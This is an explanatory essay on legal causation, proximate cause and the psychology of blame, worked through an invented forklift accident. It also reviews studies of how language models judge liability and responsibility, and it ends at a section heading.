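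One rule extends liability to harm that nobody could have predicted. A wrongdoer is liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile, so if Priya had brittle bones, Dana could not avoid liability by showing that most people would only have been bruised. The usual American example is *Vosburg v. Putney*, in which a classmate's light kick seriously injured a boy's already weakened leg. In *R v Blaue*, an English criminal case, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. The court held that her attacker had caused her death, because the rule covered her beliefs as well as her body.

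The fragile-victim rule applies only to conditions that existed before the wrongful act. It doesn't help Priya with the doctor's mistake, which came afterwards.

### When a later act breaks the chain

A later human act can end the first wrongdoer's responsibility. Lawyers say that such an act "breaks the chain of causation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this happens only if the later person acts voluntarily, independently of the first wrongdoer and as a responsible agent, and is highly culpable. Intentional harm usually qualifies and recklessness sometimes does, but ordinary negligence does not.

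Two American cases show when responsibility for an injury extends to harm from careless medical treatment. In *Thompson v. Fox* (1937), a driver broke a person's hip and a doctor allegedly treated it carelessly. The driver remained responsible for the additional harm because doctors sometimes make mistakes. In *Purchase v. Seelye* (1918), a surgeon confused a railway worker with another patient and operated on the wrong side of his groin. That mistake broke the chain of causation, so responsibility for the original injury did not extend to the harm from the operation.

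The table applies these rules to Priya. The example of the nurse comes from the second Restatement.

| What happens to Priya | Does the first wrongdoer usually answer for it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her bones are brittle and the ankle never heals | Yes | She had the condition before the accident |
| A doctor carelessly overlooks part of the fracture | Yes | Ordinary medical mistakes are a normal risk of being injured |
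| A surgeon confuses her with another patient and operates on the sound ankle | Probably not, for the sound ankle | The mistake is extreme, as in *Purchase* |
| A nurse attacks her because her manners annoy him | No | The attack is deliberate |

The hospital may also be liable for its own carelessness. A "yes" in the table means only that Priya can also claim compensation for the extra harm from those responsible for the accident.

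English law is less settled on this point. Upadhyay (2023) explains in *Breaking the chain of causation* that after *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), lawyers generally accepted that medical treatment broke the chain only if it was "grossly negligent". The High Court challenged that view in *Jenkinson v Hertfordshire County Council* (2023), on facts close to Priya's. Mr Jenkinson badly fractured his ankle when his foot went into an uncovered manhole or drain, and the council wanted to argue that negligent treatment had broken the chain. Parklane Plowden's *Breaking the chain of Causation* (2023) reports the court's holding that no special rule applies to medical treatment and that courts should treat it like any other intervening act. But Marnham (2023) explains in *Novus Actus Interveniens* that the judge only allowed the council to add the argument to its defence, and did not decide that the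 treatment had broken the chain.

Australian judges have combined the two stages more openly. In *March v Stramare* (1991), someone parked a truck in the middle of an Adelaide street at night with its hazard lights on, and a drunk, speeding driver ran into it. The truck's owners argued that his drunkenness was the real cause. The High Court disagreed, because the chance that a careless driver would hit the truck was what made parking there negligent. Chief Justice Mason treated causation as a matter of common sense that can involve value judgments, with the but-for test as a useful guide but not the only test.

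Justice McHugh agreed with the result but preferred to use the but-for test for causation and treat any further limit on liability as a matter of policy. Later legislation moved closer to his approach. The New South Wales statute of 2002, for example, requires courts to decide factual causation and scope of liability separately, and to consider why the negligent party should be responsible. *March* is therefore still famous, but it is no longer a reliable statement of the test in New South Wales.

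### Is proximate cause about causation at all?

The disagreement between Mason and McHugh resembles an older American dispute. Formalists hold that proximate cause is the ordinary idea of causation, and that judges identify the cause as a matter of fact before deciding who is liable. Realists hold that it is a policy judgment, in which a judge first decides who ought to pay and then calls that person's conduct the proximate cause. Judge Andrews took much the same view as the realists in *Palsgraf*, where he wrote that drawing the line "is practical politics".

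Some decisions are hard for formalists to explain. A court held a city responsible for leaving a dangerous hole when somebody carelessly forced a person into it, but courts did not hold the city responsible when somebody deliberately pushed a person into such a hole. The hole contributed to the harm in the same way each time, so the difference seems to be moral.

Other cases are hard for realists to explain. Many US states have barred negligence claims between close family members, so a drunk driver who ran over his wife might not have to pay her. If "proximate cause" simply meant "the person who should pay", it would be right to conclude that his driving didn't cause her injuries, but no judge would conclude that.

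Knobe and Shapiro argue that both sides are partly right. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Countless events contribute to any harm, so the law has to select among them. Proximate cause is about this selection, not about whether an act contributed.
2. When people select causes in everyday life, they are influenced by how abnormal each act was, meaning how unusual or how wrong. The experiments with the pens and the motion detector support this.
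3. The moral judgment that influences them is about the act itself, not about who should answer for the outcome. As with the deleted viruses, people see Sue, who bought one bookend, as less of a cause of the couple's owning a matching pair if Bill stole the other, although a pair of bookends is nothing to blame anyone for.
4. Court decisions follow the same pattern. When the harm needed both acts, a later act displaces the defendant's only if it is more abnormal.
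5. Judges therefore make one moral judgment about whether an act broke a norm, use it to decide what the cause was, and use that to make a different moral judgment about liability.

If this is right, formalists are correct that the causal judgment is a real step towards the decision, and realists are correct that this judgment contains a moral element.

The fourth premise is the most important one for lawyers. To avoid picking convenient cases, Knobe and Shapiro tested it on those in *Prosser and Keeton*, which was written by realists. The premise explains the medical cases well. The doctor in *Thompson* was no more at fault than the driver, while the surgeon in *Purchase* made a much worse mistake than the railway did. It also explains why a clumsy rescuer seldom breaks the chain of causation, since attempting a rescue is admirable.

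Knobe and Shapiro's account fits some other cases less well. A hotel remained liable after a burglar took jewellery from a safe that the hotel had negligently left unlocked, although burglary is worse than carelessness. Knobe and Shapiro suggest that people make an exception when the defendant had a duty to guard against the later wrong, but no experiment had tested this. In *Goneau* (1922), a railway worker fell while repairing a defective coupling between two cars. The court held that the coupling wasn't the proximate cause, although the fall was less abnormal than the railway's negligence. Knobe and Shapiro use policy to explain this result. The Restatement's risk rule explains both results more simply, because safes are locked to keep burglars out, while preventing falls isn't the reason railways maintain couplings.

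Cases with two sufficient causes are an even weaker test of Knobe and Shapiro's theory. In *Cook* (1898), a railway's fire merged with a fire of unknown origin, and the court excused the railway because the other fire would have done the damage anyway. Most American courts reject that approach. Knobe and Shapiro explain the disagreement by giving two definitions of when one cause displaces another, so their theory can fit either result but doesn't predict which one a court will reach.

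### Should judges follow ordinary intuitions?

Even if judges do reason this way, it doesn't follow that they should. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Knobe and Shapiro discuss, thinks judges make a mistake when they let a defendant's culpability affect their decision about causation, because they count the same wrong twice. He also argues that moral qualities can't help to cause an event such as a train wreck.

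Knobe and Shapiro reply that wrongness affects only which contributing cause people select, not what physically contributed. That answers the point about the train wreck but not the one about double counting. They also argue that their account isn't circular, because judging that an act was wrong differs from judging that someone should pay. But courts usually find a breach of duty before they consider proximate cause, so the breach can still count at both steps.

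*Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* makes a different objection, that law is a technical system of governance, so the general public's understanding does not determine its concepts. A judge might know exactly how people use the word "cause" and still have good reason to correct them. Most courts did this when they refused to follow *Cook*, because excusing a careless railway on account of someone else's fire gives it an undeserved windfall.

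Knobe and Shapiro justify considering abnormality on the ground that it would be unfair to make people guard against every extreme wrong. A reasonable driver allows for the car in front braking suddenly, but not for its passengers opening fire. This is a good reason to limit liability, but a court can ask directly which dangers the defendant should have guarded against. Section 29 requires something close to this.

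The argument is therefore more convincing as a description of many decisions than as advice to judges. Lawyers may be able to predict the outcome of a case without settling the dispute. *Proximate Cause Decoded* argues that the doctrine is fairly regular once one separates problems of multiple causes from problems of multiple risks.

### How models handle legal causation

Language models learn much of what they know from ordinary writing. That should help them decide how far legal responsibility extends if legal causation is the same as ordinary causation, but the everyday habits they pick up could mislead them if legal causation is a technical concept.

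*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models judge negligence similarly to laypeople. Their judgments depended more on what people normally do than on whether a precaution was worth its cost, the economic test in many textbooks. A model might therefore be too lenient with Dana if every driver at the site speeds. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and his collaborators that suggest models can also be stricter than people. In a war crimes case, human judges were slightly influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, while the AI followed the law regardless.

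*LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of liability reasoning. The researchers gave eight models the facts and claims from 1,000 Chinese tort judgments and asked for the parties, the type of dispute, the relevant statutes, the division of liability, the damages and the final judgment. GPT-4o graded the answers against what the courts had decided, and human reviewers accepted 94.9% of a sample of its grades.

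All eight models scored at least 96 out of 100 for identifying the plaintiffs. Without special instructions, they scored only 13 to 26 on liability and 7 to 31 on statutes. A prompt that set out the steps of a tort analysis helped every model. DeepSeek-R1 improved most overall, rising from 23 to 42 on liability and from 12 to 44 on statutes. Training three smaller models on general legal syllogisms (rule, facts, conclusion) lowered their overall scores. Xie and colleagues analysed two models by type of case, and both did much worse on injuries to people providing labour than on traffic accidents.

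The liability score doesn't show how well the models analysed causation, because full marks also required matching the court's percentages, remedies and legal reasons. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025) labels negligence cases for duty, breach and contributory negligence but not causation, so it doesn't test causal reasoning either.

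*DLawBench* (2026), which tests legal consultations on 461 Chinese and US cases, is more useful for identifying mistakes. The errors it lists include treating distinct legal concepts as the same, using everyday terms as legal ones, and wrongly treating a series of events as a chain of cause and effect. None of these tests gives a separate score for proximate cause.

The two stages are easy to mix up. Someone who says "The doctor made the ankle worse, so Dana didn't cause the limp" is using a point about scope to deny factual causation. Someone who says "The limp wouldn't have happened without Dana, so Dana is liable for it" is skipping the question of scope. Lawyers can also disagree about where one stage ends and the other begins. In the English case *Aaron Haley v Newcold Ltd*, one barrister argued that the amputation plainly would not have happened without the accident, so the issue was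 whether the claimant's decision to have the amputation broke the chain of causation. The other argued that the court had to decide only a question of fact and should leave the chain of causation for later.

There is better evidence that models use the wrong country's rules. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short legal and administrative prompts that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". With no added instructions, the four US-developed models used US rules in 29% of their answers to English prompts, and most of their other answers were general or compared countries. When told to give a single answer, the seven models together used US rules for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. The study was not specifically about tort law, but a user in England who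 asks for a one-line verdict could easily get a US rule.

Wang and Suresh recommend asking where the accident happened. That won't fix everything, since *Place Matters* (2025) found that the rate at which leading models invent legal facts also varies by place. A real citation can also mislead. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority must support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. A model would fail that standard if it quoted *Webb* to Priya without mentioning *Jenkinson*, or if it relied on *March* in New South Wales without checking the statute.

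A model may make the subtler mistake of blaming Dana for an injury just because Dana could foresee it, and none of these tests measures that. Even a careful forklift driver at the speed limit can foresee that the forklift might hit someone. At this step, foreseeability limits which harms a wrongdoer must answer for, and it doesn't establish that anyone did wrong. Dana's employer might have to pay for Priya's limp because medical mistakes are foreseeable, but that would not make Dana to blame for what the doctor missed.

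## Moving from cause to blame

A court can make Dana's employer pay for Priya's ankle injury without deciding how much Dana is to blame. Blame depends on what Dana knew, intended and could have done, which neither the but-for test nor the rules on scope of liability determine.

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) points out that people expect more justification for blame than for other moral criticism. Someone can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but it would sound odd to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." The blamer has to support the judgment with facts about the person. A chatbot that tells Dana "You were mostly to blame" should likewise support that judgment with facts about Dana.

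### The path model

Malle and colleagues arrange those grounds in an order, which they call the path model of blame:

1. Something happens that violates a norm.
2. A person or group caused it. If nobody did, there may be anger or sadness but no blame.
3. The person brought it about either intentionally or unintentionally.
4. If intentionally, blame depends on the person's reasons and whether they justify the act.
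5. If unintentionally, blame depends on whether the person had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so.

Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. Under the model, a person who causes harm by accident deserves blame only if they had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

People can skip steps in moving from cause to blame when they learn the relevant facts together. For example, "He forgot his wife's birthday" implies both that he didn't do it on purpose and that he had a duty to remember.

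Malle's group tested the order by telling participants about a bad event and letting them ask whatever they liked to work out who was to blame. People mostly asked about causes first. Once they knew a person had caused the event, they asked whether it was intentional, and if it was, they asked about reasons. If it was unintentional, they often asked whether the person could have prevented it, but they also asked about background details and other people's involvement. In another version, the researchers offered pieces of information, and participants were quickest to accept the kind the model predicted, even with only two seconds to decide.

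The group also tested what happens when a new fact moves someone from one branch to the other. Most people take "Eric broke Monica's arm" to describe an accident. Participants were slower to revise their blame after learning Eric's reason, which implied that he did it intentionally, than after learning whether he could have prevented it. The same group proposed the model and ran these experiments. The results are good evidence about which facts people look for and when, but they can't show that the resulting blame is fair.

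### Lee and Dana on the path

Anyone applying the model to Dana has to decide which event they are judging, because Dana drove fast on purpose but hit Priya by accident. Blame for the speeding depends on Dana's reasons, while blame for the collision depends on whether Dana had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. An answer that says "Dana deliberately broke the limit" and then treats the injury as deliberate confuses the two events.

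Before Omar's instruction is known, the natural guess is that Dana was hurrying for convenience, which is a poor reason. Drivers have a duty not to hit pedestrians, and Dana knew that a fast forklift takes longer to stop. Dana therefore deserves substantial blame for taking a known risk, but not for the extra stopping distance added by the worn brakes, which Dana did not know about.

Omar's instruction changes the reason for the speeding, but it could lower Dana's blame only as an excuse, not as a justification. A justification is a claim that the act was right in the circumstances, as it might be if Dana had been rushing to an injured colleague. An excuse is a claim that the act was wrong but that the person doesn't deserve full criticism for it, because of ignorance, incapacity or pressure.

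Its strength depends on how much choice Dana had. Yu and colleagues separate voluntariness from control. Someone who obeys a superior may not be acting freely, even without a threat, but may still have been able to do something else. Dana could have kept to the limit and accepted Omar's annoyance.

| What comes to light | Where it leads on the path | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Lee forgot the check | Unintentional, but it was his job and he had time | Substantial |
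| Lee skipped it to leave early | Intentional, with a poor reason | Greater |
| Lee left for an urgent safety repair and reported the missed check | Intentional, with a good reason | Little or none |
| Nobody had told Lee that the check was due | Unintentional, and he could not have known | Little or none |
| Dana sped to finish early | Speeding intentional, with a poor reason | Substantial |
| Omar said "hurry" but never punished drivers who kept to the limit | Speeding intentional, under mild pressure | Slightly less |
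| Omar told Dana to ignore the limit and had punished drivers who refused | Speeding intentional, under heavy pressure | Much less for Dana |

Omar's blame needs to be judged separately. He gave the instruction deliberately, and his rank counts against him. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people assigned stronger obligations to those higher in a hierarchy and blamed them more when things went wrong.

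Version B shows a problem with the idea of capacity. Neither Dana nor Lee could have prevented the injury alone, so the path model, taken literally, would excuse them both, as the but-for test did. Capacity is better understood as depending on what each could reasonably expect at the time. Dana had good reason to expect that slowing down would protect pedestrians, and Lee had good reason to expect the same of checking the brakes. They therefore deserve the same criticism as in version A.

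### Rival accounts of blame

Yu and colleagues summarise the path model's predecessors. In Kelly Shaver's 1985 model, people first judge whether a human being caused the harm. They then consider whether that person foresaw it, intended it and acted without coercion, and finally consider justifications and excuses. In Bernard Weiner's 1995 model, people consider whether the cause lay in the person or the situation, whether the person could control it and whether there were mitigating circumstances. They then judge responsibility rather than blame. In research that Weiner reviewed, people did not blame someone whose obesity came from an uncontrollable medical condition, but might if a change of diet would have helped.

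All three models require most of the same facts about Dana. Malle and colleagues add that the next question should be about reasons if the harm was intentional and about prevention if it was not. They also avoid the word "responsibility", because researchers have used it to mean causation, duty, intention and blame. A user who asks a chatbot "Who was responsible?" may also mean any of these, and the chatbot may answer in a different sense from the one the user meant.

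A more basic disagreement is whether people look at the evidence before they blame. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that they react immediately to whatever seems good or bad about an event, and that a bad impression leads them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. He calls this blame validation. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, add that blame validation can overwhelm a tendency to forgive. For example, a manager who already disliked Dana might decide that Omar's instruction was too vague to count.

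Malle and colleagues reply that many supposed distortions are reasonable inferences. In Alicke's experiment with the speeding driver, people may have assumed that a man hiding cocaine drove less carefully than one hiding a present, but nobody asked them whether they did. Another study described a homeowner who shot a man he took for an intruder. Participants blamed the homeowner more if the man was his daughter's boyfriend than if he was a burglar, and their view of how negligent the homeowner had been accounted for almost all of the difference.

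Some of these studies also had a control group that learned nothing about the victim. Participants given the burglar version assigned less blame than that group, but those given the boyfriend version typically did not assign significantly more, even though a wish to blame should have led them to.

Their own experiments on changing one's mind support the same conclusion. In four studies, participants lowered their blame after hearing an excuse about as much as they raised it after hearing something damning, and they ended up at the same average level as people who had received all the facts at once. If people wanted to blame, they would have held on to high blame and readily increased low blame. A sound model should likewise reach the same judgment of Dana whether Omar appears in the first message or the fifth.

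The evidence on character is harder for Malle and colleagues to dismiss. In experiments by Alicke and Ethan Zell, people blamed an unpleasant man more than a pleasant one for accidentally hitting a cyclist, even though what made him unpleasant played no part in causing the accident. Malle and colleagues suggest that participants still used his character to judge how careful he was or what his motives were. They cite a study by Janice Nadler in which a similar effect disappeared when each participant judged both a good and a bad character.

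That defence is hard to refute, since almost any detail could be a clue to something. Malle and colleagues accept that justified inferences are difficult to tell from biased ones in invented stories, because there is no underlying truth to check them against. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* offers a middle position, in which judgments of blame and cause may influence each other repeatedly. That would fit the earlier finding that people rate someone as more of a cause when that person breaks a rule.

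### Outcome, hindsight and luck

Suppose Priya had stopped to answer her phone and Dana had driven past without hitting anyone. Dana's driving would have been just as risky, but probably nobody would be asking about blame. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning the result, how predictable it was.

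Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Students read about medical decisions and gambles, with all the information the decision-maker had. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. The students who were asked said outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects people's judgment of whether a city should take a costly precaution against flooding. About three quarters of the people who judged the precaution in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those who judged it after a flood found the city negligent for not taking it. An instruction designed to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

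The same thing could happen to Lee. Before the accident, Lee may have had ten machines to inspect and no report of a fault on this one, but afterwards it seems obvious that someone should have tested its brakes.

Malle and colleagues think outcomes affect blame less than is generally believed. They cite a meta-analysis by Jennifer Robbennolt in which the average correlation between the severity of an outcome and blame was 0.17, so severity accounted for about 3% of the variation in blame. For responsibility, the correlation was 0.08. But an effect that is small on average across many studies can still be large in a close case, and participants in the flood experiment made the sort of judgment about precautions that decides many negligence claims.

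Whether luck *should* affect blame is a separate dispute, which philosophers call the problem of moral luck. One argument that it should not is that people deserve criticism only for what they control, and Dana did not control whether Priya stopped for her phone. On the other side, serious harm is often evidence of serious carelessness, and people treat killing a pedestrian as a graver violation than bumping into one. In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery questioned whether most people have the intuition that creates the problem. When participants compared a lucky and an unlucky person side by side, the vast majority judged them equally blameworthy, though the outcome had more effect on their judgments about punishment. When separate groups each saw only one of the two, the outcome did affect blame, largely because people thought the unlucky person had been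 more negligent.

The side-by-side result is the better guide for advice because it comes from people who could see that only luck differed. Dana is answerable for an injury in only one version, but the driving was equally careless in both. The outcome may be useful evidence when the facts are unclear. But if the forklift's log records the speed, the broken ankle adds no evidence about how fast Dana drove.

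SAB-Bench, the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, contains only stories that end badly, so it can't show whether models have these biases. A developer could reduce the risk by telling one copy of the model only what Lee knew that morning, asking it which precautions were reasonable, and revealing the accident afterwards. Hiding the ending will probably work better than telling the model to ignore it, because such an instruction failed in the flood experiment.

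### Blaming the victim, and who the parties are

Priya's route also has to go through the path. Blaming her requires not only that her route was a cause, but also that she knew or should have known about the path and had a reasonable way to use it.

Imagining how a victim could have escaped may encourage blame. Malle and colleagues describe a study of judgments about rape in which people who focused on what the victim could have done differently were more likely to think she could have prevented it, and in turn to blame her. The but-for test requires the same exercise. A model that applies the test to Priya should therefore not stop at "she could have stayed on the path", but also check what she knew and what anyone had told her.

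Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, reply to Malle and colleagues that cases of blaming rape victims may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Malle and colleagues' path to blame starts with a person who caused a violation, but a rape victim is the person who was violated. Malle and colleagues can partly accommodate these cases through "preset values", the assumptions that people bring with them. They cite research in which people who saw rape as a sexual act rather than a violent one assigned the victim a larger part in causing it. Such assumptions explain how the blame arises without justifying it.

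Victim-blaming can be hard to spot because people avoid doing it openly. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (Hafer, Rubel and Drolet, 2019) reports three online studies of US residents that support this. People may reject the statement that a victim is to blame and still trace the suffering to something the victim could control. Counting explicit statements of blame would also miss a chatbot that assures Dana that "nobody is saying it was the courier's fault" and then spends most of its answer on her route.

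Who the parties are can affect blame legitimately or illegitimately. Omar's position as supervisor matters because it gave him duties that Dana lacked, whereas his race, sex or social standing gave him no such duties. But people tend to face less pressure to give good evidence when they blame someone who has low status or belongs to another group, so they may find a visiting courier easier to blame than a respected manager on the same facts.

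Yu and colleagues assigned names and genders at random in their invented scenes, which helps prevent a model from relying on a recurring name. They broke down their published results by relationship and mental state but not by gender, so the results don't show whether models blame men and women differently. Testing that would require pairs of stories that differ only in a name or a background detail.

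### How closely models match expert judgments

An early comparison suggested that models respond to some of the right facts. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) asked people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 about characters who faced a dilemma. All three attributed more intention to the character and found the conduct less acceptable when the harm was a means to a goal rather than a side effect, and when the harm was avoidable. Whether the character acted or failed to act made no clear difference.

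SAB-Bench, published in October 2026, goes further, with separate questions about responsibility and blame. One part has invented scenes, such as a learner driver's car hitting a cyclist during a driving test, or the artillery strike described at the start. Yu and colleagues varied what each person knew, intended or could control. The other part retells disputes from Reddit as short, neutral stories. Every story exists in English and Chinese.

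Two experts in social psychology used a scale of none, low, medium and high to rate how responsible each person was and how much blame they deserved. They did not see the models' answers, each other's ratings or the original Reddit posts. They gave the same rating on 7,639 of 8,800 questions (86.8%), and Yu and colleagues kept only those.

The researchers scored 32 models on accuracy and rank correlation. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a model chose the same level as the experts. Rank correlation measures how closely a model's ranking of the people in an invented scene matches the experts' ranking, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Grok-4.3 did best overall, with 58.0% accuracy and a rank correlation of 0.627.

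| | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of 32 models | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy, Grok-4.3 | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Rank correlation, average of 32 models | 0.348 | 0.400 |
| Rank correlation, Grok-4.3 | 0.552 | 0.702 |

Most models matched the experts' exact level more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked people better by blame. A model that is consistently too harsh or too lenient can get the levels wrong and still get the order right. For example, the experts might give the general no blame, the soldier low blame and the platoon leader medium blame, while a model gives them low, medium and high. Yu and colleagues think models miss the exact level of blame more often because setting it takes finer judgments about severity and mitigating circumstances.

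The distribution of the experts' answers probably affects these results too. In the invented scenes, "high" was the correct answer to 38% of the responsibility questions, while the most common blame level was correct for 27% of the blame questions. A program that always gave the most common answer would have a wider gap between its responsibility and blame scores than the models' 3.3 points. Blame ratings were also spread almost evenly over the four levels, which probably made the differences between people in a scene clearer and easier to rank. The models' lower accuracy on blame is therefore weak evidence that they understand it less well, and Grok-4.3 was more accurate on blame than on responsibility.

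Scenes with a chain of command are the closest to Dana and Omar's case. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 in scenes where nobody had authority over anyone else, but 0.320 in scenes where one person gave another orders. The experts also agreed with each other somewhat less often about responsibility when orders were involved, so part of the drop may be because those scenes were harder to judge.

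Telling models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 43.1%. Listing the five considerations for them (intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control and obligation) raised it to 41.9%, and asking them to review their first answer did not help. A fixed rule given the correct values of all five scored 46.9% on blame, above the average model but well below Grok-4.3. It scored only 33.5% on responsibility, so knowing the right facts is evidently not enough without a good way of combining them.

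The models' scores measure agreement with two people, only on questions where those two agreed with each other, so harder cases may be missing. For several leading developers, the models tested were smaller or older ones, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models tended to score higher, so the strongest current systems would probably do better.

### What the hidden states add

Yu and colleagues then applied the probes described earlier to five open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Intention and obligation were the easiest of the five considerations to detect. In Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, the probes identified them correctly nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the invented scenes, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of story and tested it on an eighth, so it could not succeed just by recognising a familiar setting.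 Probes trained on scrambled labels scored near 50%.

The researchers then shifted the hidden states just before the verdict. A shift towards obligation, for instance, should raise blame. A setting passed only if the verdict moved in the expected direction on significantly more than half of the questions, compared with no shift, a random shift and a shift derived from scrambled labels. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at layers 60% and 80% of the way through the network. Control over the outcome passed least often. Foreknowledge passed for both judgments in the Llama models but only for responsibility in the Qwen models.

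These results don't show that the models follow Malle's path. The path takes considerations in order and branches at one point, while the experiment tested each consideration separately and mostly at the last moment. When the researchers made the change before the model had started to reason, the effects were less consistent. The considerations also tend to occur together in stories, so pushing the model towards one may also push it partly towards another.

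A model can pass the test by responding to a factor such as obligation in the right direction and still reach poor verdicts. Llama-3.2-1B passed for intention and obligation, but it matched the experts on only about 14% of responsibility questions, and its ranking of people by blame was almost unrelated to theirs.

### When patients share responsibility for their illness

Judging someone responsible doesn't settle what should happen to them. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested how models connect judgments of responsibility to decisions about consequences. They adapted earlier experiments about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

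Models and people rated Patient B almost equally responsible for the behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, compared with 9.4% of answers from the reasoning configurations and 24.7% from the others. Most configurations chose between the patients at random nearly every time. Models also rated it more unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9 for people.

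Most models that rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random first acknowledged that responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside in favour of equal treatment. Written reasoning can be incomplete, but here it matches the fairness ratings. Extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in five of the seven models but did not bring their choices closer to people's.

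Hosseini and colleagues don't treat the human answers as correct, and there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who receives an organ. But the gap means a user can't infer a model's recommendation from its answer about who was responsible. If a manager asks whether Dana was at fault and whether to dismiss Dana, the second answer may rest on a principle of fairness that was absent from the first. The model should state that principle so the manager can disagree with it.

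The models were much less willing than people to say that Patient B was "at fault" for missing out on the kidney, even when they accepted that Patient B was responsible. The type of behaviour made little difference to either group, and neither judged drug use much more harshly than a bad diet. That contrasts with the effect of cocaine in Alicke's speeding story, though the drug there was the driver's motive rather than a cause of the harm.

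Models and people also differed in how much weight they gave to what the patient could have known. The researchers varied whether Patient B knew the health risk, could easily have found out, or had no ready access to the information. People's ratings barely changed, but the models assigned much less responsibility and fault when the patient had no ready access. They treated a misinformed patient in much the same way, and it made almost no difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI.

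On this point the AI models' judgments were closer than people's to the path model, which treats foresight as part of the capacity to prevent harm. If the pattern carries over to accidents, an AI model would make a large allowance for Dana not knowing the brakes were worn, perhaps larger than Dana's colleagues would make. It should make no allowance for the speed, which Dana knew about.

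## Dividing responsibility among several people

An insurer may accept that Dana, Lee, Omar and Priya all contributed to the accident and still want to know how much responsibility each should bear. People usually express this as a percentage, and a chatbot will readily give one. But "Dana was 60% at fault" could mean that Dana's speed accounted for 60% of the cause, that Dana behaved worse than the other three combined, or that Dana should pay 60% of the costs.

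Dividing causation into shares makes sense only when contributions add up, as in a tug-of-war. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) contrasts such cases with tasks in which every team member must succeed and tasks in which one success is enough. In version A of the accident, removing any one of the worn brakes, the speed or Priya's route prevents the whole injury, so no measurement could show that the speed caused 60% of it.

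A share of culpability compares how badly people behaved, which has no natural unit. Each person's share of the damages is a legal result, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts may base it on the strength of each causal connection as well as the degree of fault. Causal strength matters most under strict liability, where there may be no fault to compare.

### A formula for degrees of responsibility

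Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to grade causes. They take the structural equations as known and count *k*, the fewest other changes needed before the act makes the difference to the outcome. Then:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

An act that is not a cause scores 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Each voter scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter's vote decided the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters on the winning side scores 1, because each of their votes decides the result.

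In version A, each person's act is a but-for cause, so Lee, Dana and Priya each score 1. In version B, Dana's speed makes a difference only if somebody first repairs the brakes. That is one change, so Dana scores 1/2. Lee also scores 1/2, for the same reason, and Priya still scores 1.

Priya, who broke an ankle, therefore gets the highest score in version B, which shows that the formula doesn't measure blame. The scores also add up to different totals, 3 in version A and 2 in version B. A program that rescaled the version B scores to 100% would assign 50% to Priya and 25% each to Lee and Dana, even if nobody had shown Priya the path.

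Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a person could have expected before acting:

degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

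Suppose the service log showed that the brake pads were nearly worn out. A mechanic who had read it might have expected a 4% chance of an accident like version A, a 2% chance of one like version B and a 94% chance of no accident. Relative to those beliefs, Lee's degree of blame is 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.05. If he never opened the log and was certain that the brakes were fine, his degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example of a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects, and point out that a lawyer would argue about what the doctor should have known. The formula doesn't determine what someone should have known. It also leaves out intentions and justifications, by design, so Lee's 0.05 doesn't represent a 5% share of any total.

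### How people judge members of a group

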